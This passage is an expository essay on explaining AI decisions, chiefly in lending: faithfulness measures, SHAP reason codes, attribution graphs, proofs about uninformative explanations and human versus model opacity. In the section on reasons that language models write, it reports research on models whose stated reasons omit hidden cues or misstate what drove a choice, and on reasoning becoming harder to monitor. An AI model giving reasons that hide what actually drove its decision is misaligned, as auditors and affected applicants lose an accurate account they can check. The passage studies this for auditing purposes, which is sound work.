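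This example proves only that the measures can disagree, but other research from 2026 suggests that they often do. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, compared how different faithfulness measures ranked the same explanation methods. One measure correlated moderately with several others (about 0.5 to 0.65), while two did not correlate with the rest. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two measures to explanations that language models had written for one set of questions. Averaged over four models, the measures disagreed on 48% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

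Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures test different claims, so choosing the most accurate one and discarding the others would misunderstand the problem. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her income and her loan, it might mean that the model would not have refused her without them, or that they were enough for a refusal whatever else was in her file. Either claim can be true while the other is false. The auditor therefore has to decide, based on the explanation's purpose, what it is supposed to claim before measuring whether it is faithful.

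They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in their scores among the factors using a version of the Shapley formula behind SHAP, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice is supposed to explain why the applicant didn't qualify. The procedure allows such a profile, but the bank's illustration used a much more favourable one.

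They also show how the procedure can leave out a reason the applicant needs. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley formula splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the figure for credit use would lower the score by the full 4, more than correcting either named factor would. If that figure is wrong, nothing in the notice would lead the applicant to check it.

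Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would fix this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing only one makes no difference, so this ranking would give neither factor any weight. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement. Their approach shows what a measure assumes, so an auditor can question those assumptions, but it doesn't settle which measure a lender should use. A supervisor could at least require lenders to choose and justify their measure before they see the results.

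### Reasons that language models write

A language model can explain its own output in ordinary sentences, which is convenient for users, but an auditor still has to check the explanation. One test is to change the input in a way that affects the answer, then see whether the stated reasons mention the change. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and an auditor adds a note to some files saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model refuses more of those applicants but cites only their income, its stated reasons leave out something that influenced the decision.

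Miles Turpin and colleagues used hidden cues of this kind in 2023, and researchers at the AI company Anthropic did so in 2025 with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Both groups found that models don't always mention the cues that influence them. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they concern older models and the test is becoming less useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted cues sway newer models less often. A test that relies on cues will therefore find fewer failures even if the models have become no better at explaining themselves.

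Mayne and colleagues tested instead whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next:

1. A language model answers a question about one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers select a similar case from real data that differs in no more than two features.
3. Another language model predicts how the first will answer the similar case, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it.
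4. The first model answers the similar case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are 80% correct without the explanation and 86% correct with it, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the reader.

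The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of between 11% and 37%. Gains varied widely by subject, averaging 43% for predictions of diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five reader models predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An auditor who relied on the stated principle would have missed that the choice depended on gender.

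Despite that example, Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models generally conceal social bias. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more likely to accompany changes in education or occupation than changes in sex, race or age. The models seemed mainly to have trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task. But none of them had an obvious incentive to conceal anything, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model that did.

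An explanation can be helpful without drawing on knowledge of the model's workings. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain from explanations fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 family. The models' own explanations were better in all five families tested, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider can't observe. But the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it came from having a sensible reason for the answer, which another model could supply just as well.

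People seem to gain less from explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question that GPT-4, an older model, had answered, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4% with it, a difference that could be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

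The volunteers' comments help explain this. They did well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question, but had to guess when the question changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

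Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models, and explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. But on the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for people in such tests, and Mayne and colleagues' results may apply more to automated auditing tools than to loan applicants.

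Written reasoning may also become a less complete record, because models increasingly solve hard problems without showing any (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). An auditor can still change one item in an applicant's file, run the model several times on each version to allow for random variation, and compare the decisions. This shows whether the item affects the decision, regardless of any reasons in the model's output.

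## Whether poor explanations are a failure of communication or true opacity

An applicant may learn nothing useful from a bank's explanation for any of three reasons. The bank may have withheld what she needs to know, it may have told her in a form she can't use, or its model may be too complicated for any short explanation to be accurate. A law can make the bank disclose more, and a designer can rewrite its letters, but neither solves the third problem.

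Jenna Burrell drew a similar distinction in 2016. She called algorithms opaque because people who receive their output rarely have "any concrete sense of how or why" it came about (quoted in *On the opacity of deep neural networks*). She traced this to deliberate secrecy, most people's lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of machine learning. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) adapt these three kinds of opacity and add the problem of nonintuitiveness. They call a model inscrutable if its rules are too complex, numerous and interdependent to follow, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't see why they should hold.

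### Too complex or merely strange

Secrecy and lack of training are not unique to machine learning. A bank could also keep a human committee's criteria secret, and most people can't read the source code of ordinary software. Firms withhold details to stop applicants from gaming the model or to protect trade secrets, though European courts no longer accept trade secrecy as a sufficient reason in every case.

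Inscrutability is more distinctive. Selbst and Barocas test for it by asking whether a person could work through in their head how the model turns inputs into outputs. Four properties make this easier, and the invented bank's formula has all of them:

- It is linear, because each extra year in the job always adds one point.
- It is monotonic, because more income never lowers the score.
- It is continuous, because a small change in income never makes the score jump.
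- It has few dimensions, because it uses only three features.

A model can be easy to follow and still be nonintuitive. Suppose a bank gave applicants two extra points for applying on a Tuesday because past Tuesday applicants had repaid more often. An applicant could calculate her score correctly and still ask what Tuesdays have to do with repaying a loan. A fuller description of the model wouldn't answer her. Selbst and Barocas argue that the bank would have to explain how it developed the model, including which alternatives it considered and why it kept this feature. They also doubt that restricting models to causal relationships would solve the problem, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as complicated and unexpected as correlations.

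Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) distinguish between models that their developers can't follow, models whose scientific basis subject experts don't know, and models that make no sense to lay users. The invented bank's formula might baffle an applicant who dislikes arithmetic, but a friend could explain it to her in five minutes. The claim that no short and true account exists is much stronger, because it has to hold for the bank's own data scientists too.

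### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different result if somebody changes one thing and then tests whether readers can predict the model's decisions.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank withholds information | Give a competent outsider the model and its data | The outsider writes a short account that lets readers predict new decisions |
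| The bank conveys it badly | Keep the content and change the wording or format | Readers predict new decisions better |
| No short and true account exists | Give experts full access and let them write any short account they like | Readers who understand the account still mispredict new decisions |
| The model is nonintuitive | Give readers the model's rules | Readers predict new decisions well but can't see why the rules make sense |

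Few experiments cleanly separate poor communication from true opacity, but VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment on loan refusals comes close. Ranges improved readers' understanding much more than diagrams did, which suggests that most of the difficulty came from missing information.

Showing that no short, true explanation exists is harder, because experts who fail to find one may have overlooked it. A proof can settle the question for particular kinds of explanation, since it covers every way of wording or displaying them.

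### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues supply proofs of this kind in a paper they revised in November 2026. They start from what the recipient already knows about the model, and define three sets:

F = all the models the recipient thinks the bank might be using

F(predict) = the models in F that give this applicant the output she received

F(explain) = the models in F(predict) that also fit the explanation she received

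An explanation is informative if it tells the recipient something about how the model treats other people's files. A hypothetical test is to draw a random sample of those files and list every combination of outputs that the models in F(predict) could give them. The explanation is informative if, for some sample size, there is a chance that the models in F(explain) can't produce every combination on the list.

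Suppose a bank looks only at income, and its applicants earn €20,000, €30,000, €40,000, €50,000 or €60,000. It refuses an applicant with €30,000 and tells her it would have approved her with €50,000. The table compares what she can conclude if she knows the bank uses a single cut-off with what she can conclude if its model might follow any pattern.

| | Single cut-off | Any pattern |
|---|---|---|
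| Possible models at the start | 6 | 32 |
| Models that fit the refusal | 4 | 16 |
| Models that also fit the explanation | 2 | 8 |
| Decision at €20,000 | Refusal | Unknown |
| Decision at €40,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Decision at €60,000 | Approval | Unknown |

The explanation is the same in both columns. If she knows there is a cut-off, the explanation lets her infer that €60,000 is also enough. Otherwise, the eight remaining models cover every possible combination of decisions at the other three incomes, so she learns only about an income of exactly €50,000. In the proofs, features vary continuously, so the chance that anyone else has exactly the file in the counterfactual is zero.

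The same thing happens with gradients, which are lists of how steeply the score rises or falls with each feature at the applicant's own file. LIME's weights are a close relative. Let x be income in units of €10,000, and compare two models:

score = 2x

score = 2x + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

The second score is never more than 0.01 points away from the first, so practically everyone gets the same treatment from both models. But the second score contains a tiny wave that repeats about every €63 of income, which makes the score's slope swing between −8 and 12. An applicant at the wrong point on the wave would learn that extra income counts heavily against her, although someone who earned €10,000 more would score about two points higher. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative about linear models but uninformative if the model might contain such waves, however small.

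They prove similar results for other common methods. In the table, a decision tree's depth is the largest number of yes-or-no tests it applies to any one file.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model might be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | The slope is limited and can change only at a limited rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
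| Anchors rule with some exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited, or the score changes at a limited rate and the bank also reports the counterfactual's score |

A limit on depth helps because a tree with at most three yes-or-no questions on any path has at most eight end points, each with one output. The applicant's own result accounts for one of them and a counterfactual accounts for another, which leaves six for everyone else instead of seven. With a limit on how fast the score changes, a counterfactual also covers similar files. If the score can change by at most two points per €10,000 of income, and the file in the counterfactual scores one point above the threshold, every otherwise identical file with an income within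 €5,000 of it is approved too.

The result for SHAP is surprising because it also covers models that just add up a separate contribution from each feature. For these models, SHAP correctly calculates how far each contribution is above or below average. But if income's contribution can change arbitrarily between nearby incomes, knowing the contribution at €30,000 doesn't help predict it at €30,100.

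Two kinds of explanation are informative even for very complex trees. One is an Anchors rule that always holds, because everyone it covers gets the same decision. The other is a counterfactual that is truly the closest to the applicant's file, because every closer file must get the decision she got. In practice, search programs can't guarantee that a counterfactual is the closest.

The bank can't fix an uninformative explanation by presenting it better or acting in good faith, because the explanation doesn't contain the information. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of gradients, SHAP explanations or ordinary counterfactuals remains uninformative about these models. The same holds for Anchors rules that have exceptions and don't overlap. An auditor who averages thousands of SHAP values therefore can't be certain of anything about the next file.

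But certainty is a demanding standard. An applicant who learns that €50,000 would have been enough can reasonably expect that €51,000 would be too, because few lenders use models that would accept the lower amount and reject the higher one. Günther and colleagues leave it to future research to extend the proofs to conclusions that are only probably true. They also regard these explanations as useful rough guides for finding software faults or exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

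An explanation can contain some information and still be almost useless. A decision tree limited to a depth of 30 can have about a billion end points, so one counterfactual rules out very little. The proofs establish whether an explanation contains any information, not how much. They also apply only to tabular data, such as loan files, and not to text or language models.

The proofs don't show that every poor explanation results from opacity. If the bank's model has a single cut-off and the bank doesn't mention it, the applicant is in the right-hand column of the income table only because of that omission. Adding one sentence to say that there is a single cut-off would make the same explanation informative. If the model is irregular, the bank has no such sentence to add, and the model is opaque in the strict sense. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model allows useful local explanations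 for everyone only if it is already simple.

### Tracing the steps inside a language model

Researchers with full access to a model don't have to rely on local explanations like these. They can try to follow its internal calculations directly, and a record of how often they succeed is some evidence of how often a short and true account exists. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They drew attribution graphs, which are maps of how one part of a calculation affected another:

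1. They trained a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million internal units, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Texas.
2. For a single prompt, they calculated which units influenced which others, and removed the weak connections.
3. They grouped units with related meanings by hand.
4. They suppressed or swapped some of the groups in the original model to see if its output changed as the graph predicted.

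In one prompt, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the short explanation "it first identified the state" is true of part of the calculation.

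Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, although they backed up the cases they published with experiments like the one on Texas. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They conclude that a faithful description apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", and that their simplified diagrams nearly always leave something out.

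A better tool might find short explanations for some of the other three-quarters of the prompts, because the replacement model is imperfect and the method doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. The one-quarter figure therefore measures what researchers could explain in early 2025, which is the practical limit for an auditor but not a limit on what can be explained.

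Later figures depend heavily on the choice of cases. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), a language model did the grouping instead of people and found the intermediate step for 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. These were short factual questions with a known intermediate step, so although the result shows that software can take over some of the work, it doesn't show that researchers can explain 97% of what language models do.

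Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, using 926 failures by small open models on standard benchmarks for following instructions, acting as agents, mathematics and programming. They used a different method to trace why the model chose a wrong word over a right one. For each failure, they first had to identify the word where the answer went wrong and an alternative that would have put it back on track. They could do this clearly enough for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, or about 200 in all.

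The method Tan and colleagues used revealed a likely reason for most of the failures they selected on three of the four benchmarks. In one case, a model used a comma although the user had forbidden commas, and the trace showed that the word "commas" in the instructions had too little influence. Many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained. For instance, the trace didn't reveal why a model wrote a wrong digit after calculating a power, and explaining that error might require following individual neurons. They excluded failures without a clear turning point, and some of those may have no brief explanation, since an error can build up over many steps.

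These results make true opacity a more plausible reason for poor explanations of language models than of loan models. A lender's model might use 20 features that its staff chose, while a language model's answer can depend on thousands of words and a vast number of internal connections. But short accounts of particular steps exist even for language models, so opacity varies from one output to the next.

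### Concepts without words

Some short explanations may exist that no one can put into words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. A model's concept of good writing, for example, may only partly overlap with ours. They argue that we should therefore treat understanding AI as a problem of communication between people and machines, and coin new words for the concepts that one side lacks.

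Their best-known example is from 2016, when AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised human experts. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern that people had never noticed and still don't understand.

A new word needs a useful level of detail. A list of every calculation in a network is accurate but useless for conversation, like a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table. Saying that a chess program will give up pieces for a better position is easy to understand but too vague to help anyone predict its next move. Hewitt and colleagues think successful words fall between these extremes, because people stop using words that are too specific or too general.

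New words might also stop researchers from reading familiar ideas into a model. OpenAI gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. The attribution graphs support this caution. Lindsey and colleagues grouped under "Texas" a unit that responds to text about law and government in Texas, so the label leaves out part of what the unit does.

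One objection to coining new words is that a longer description in existing language can always replace one. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but reply that it would be as awkward as describing a house every time we wanted to mention one. Their reply makes a new word a matter of convenience. A short word could be worth learning for a loan officer who uses a model every day, but an applicant who receives one letter might never use it again, so a longer description would serve her better.

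Another objection is that the gap will close by itself as models improve, since they already write and converse much more like people than earlier ones did. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen once machines surpass people, because we can't yet have words for things we don't know how to do. Some critics would rather map every part of a network. Hewitt and colleagues reply that biologists have mapped all the nerve connections of a small worm and still don't understand it well.

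One demonstration added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word made the model write answers of a requested length, and another made it vary its answers more. This shows that a new word can help people control a model, but it is weaker evidence that the word helps them understand the model. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) also reports what models said when asked what their new words meant. One model had learned a word that made it give wrong answers, and its descriptions of the word conveyed that such answers were incorrect. However, some of the questions produced no useful description, and a model's account of itself needs to be checked like any other account.

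The vocabulary problem is probably minor in lending. Selbst and Barocas note that models for decisions such as credit mostly use features that experts have defined, such as length of employment, so the inputs already have names. The problem is more serious for models that build their own features from images or text.

### What chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that human players lacked but could learn.

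They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a list of numbers v. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with a sequence it rated worse, and looked for the v with the smallest total size that satisfies:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen sequence, z⁻ is its activity along the worse one, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The concept is therefore at least as strong throughout the chosen sequence as in the worse one. The researchers also reversed the inequality to look for concepts that the chosen sequence avoids.

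Schut and colleagues removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts because those concepts didn't help a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's own games didn't represent those concepts better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero chose, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

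| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the opening puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened the defences around the opponent's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

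Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a grandmaster who apparently failed to learn one concept, which involved using extra space on the board instead of recovering lost material. It also reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the new puzzles but played a different one, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

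A study of four people can't establish much, and this one had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves, although players at this level do that anyway. The selection of concepts also favoured teachable ones, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

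Even so, the experiment suggests that some apparent opacity is a failure of communication. The network already contained the concepts, and experts began to use them after seeing a few well-chosen examples. The method suits loan officers and auditors better than an applicant who hopes to learn how a lender's model works. She has no expertise in lending, usually sees one decision, and has no reason to spend hours studying other people's files.

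### Replacing the opaque model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. In 2019, as Günther and colleagues recount, she called for an end to post-hoc explanations, which can be "misleading and often wrong".

Afroogh and colleagues support the same conclusion with a logical argument. If a simpler second model matched an opaque model completely, the opaque model would no longer be a black box, because we could read the second one instead. So an explanation of a model that remains opaque must be wrong or incomplete somewhere, or nobody knows whether it is right. This argument is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model. A short account of a single decision can be true even when the whole model is too complex to describe, as the Dallas example shows.

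The main objection to interpretable models is that they may be less accurate. Rudin's well-known counterexample is a rule of a few lines that uses only age, sex and earlier offences. It predicted whether defendants in Florida would be rearrested about as accurately as COMPAS, a secret commercial program. Interpretable models can also come close to the accuracy of opaque ones in lending. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) also think post-hoc explanations are of little value to lawmakers, but they warn that in some cases, in medicine and elsewhere, choosing an interpretable model means accepting lower accuracy. They would rather face that trade-off openly than pretend that an explanation removes it.

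A bank can calculate the cost of the lost accuracy. Suppose that for every 1,000 applicants, a simpler model approves five more people who default and refuses five more who would have repaid. If a default costs €3,000 and a repaid loan earns €1,000, the simpler model costs the bank €15,000 + €5,000 = €20,000, or €20 per applicant. That might be worth paying for decisions that staff can check and applicants can contest. Five more missed tumours per 1,000 scans would be much harder to accept, and there may be no interpretable model that performs nearly as well on photographs or free text. Rudin's proposal is therefore strongest for decisions about loans, jobs and benefits that are based on a short list of recorded facts.

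The informativeness proofs suggest that a lender could limit how fast its model's score can change, and tell applicants the limit, instead of making the model small enough to read in full. A counterfactual with a comfortable margin would then also hold for similar files. The limit would have to be strict enough to be useful, which might again reduce accuracy.

An interpretable model solves only some of the problems that Selbst and Barocas describe. The bank could still keep the model secret, and the rule about Tuesdays would be as strange in a short formula as in a neural network. But staff would notice the rule and could decide whether to keep it.

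### Whether human deciders are any clearer

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding much more transparency from algorithms than from people is a double standard. Nobody can inspect a loan officer's brain, but we accept the officer's decision if they give sensible reasons for it, even though they may have come up with those reasons afterwards. By the same standard, a bank should have to give reasons for an automated decision but not a full account of its model's calculations.

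Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, supports the comparison with a practical definition of opacity based on the work of the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque if the person responsible can't follow the steps from input to output in the time available. Human minds are often opaque to each other in this sense, and sometimes to themselves.

Experiments published in 2022 by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues help explain why opacity bothers people less in human decisions than in algorithmic ones. Participants believed they understood human decisions better, even though both kinds were black boxes to them. The researchers attribute this partly to projection, in which people assume others decide as they themselves would. People make this assumption less readily about an algorithm. A loan applicant may therefore feel that she understands an officer's refusal because she can imagine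 refusing someone herself, whatever the officer's real reason was.

The finding weakens the common intuition that human decisions are transparent, but it doesn't prove that people and models are equally opaque. Projection is sometimes accurate, because people have a lot in common. A fairer comparison would test whether applicants predict a loan officer's next decisions better than a model's.

One reply to the double-standard objection is that people can be held to account in ways that algorithms can't. United Nations University's *Rational opacity governing intelligence beyond understanding* accepts that human institutions have always been opaque, but points out that people can question, appeal and eventually overturn a flawed human judgment. A biased algorithm that makes millions of decisions a day can make them faster than these procedures can handle. This is a good argument for giving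 refused applicants a human reviewer, but less clearly one for explaining the model, because a reviewer who looks at the applicant's file afresh might correct the decision without knowing how the model reached it.

A biased model can harm more people than a biased loan officer, because it may affect every applicant to the bank and not only those who come to one desk. Applicants who try another bank may be assessed by the same model. It is therefore reasonable to check a model more thoroughly than a single officer.

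The comparison with human reasons also works only if the reasons a bank gives are connected to the decision. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* focuses on explanations meant to justify a decision, for example so that the person affected can challenge it. A loan officer who has to write down reasons may reconsider when they look weak. If a bank generates its reasons after the model has decided, writing them doesn't affect the decision, and they may not match what the model did. The reasons people give can be just as poor a match for how they decided, but then the consistent response is to distrust both.

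Models can also meet a stricter standard more easily than people can. An auditor can run thousands of loan files through a bank's model twice, changing only the applicant's sex. A loan officer would remember the first version of a file and notice the test. The bank can also choose a simpler model that people can read, an option it doesn't have with loan officers. If that model would decide about as well, the fact that officers are opaque too is a poor reason to use an unreadable one.
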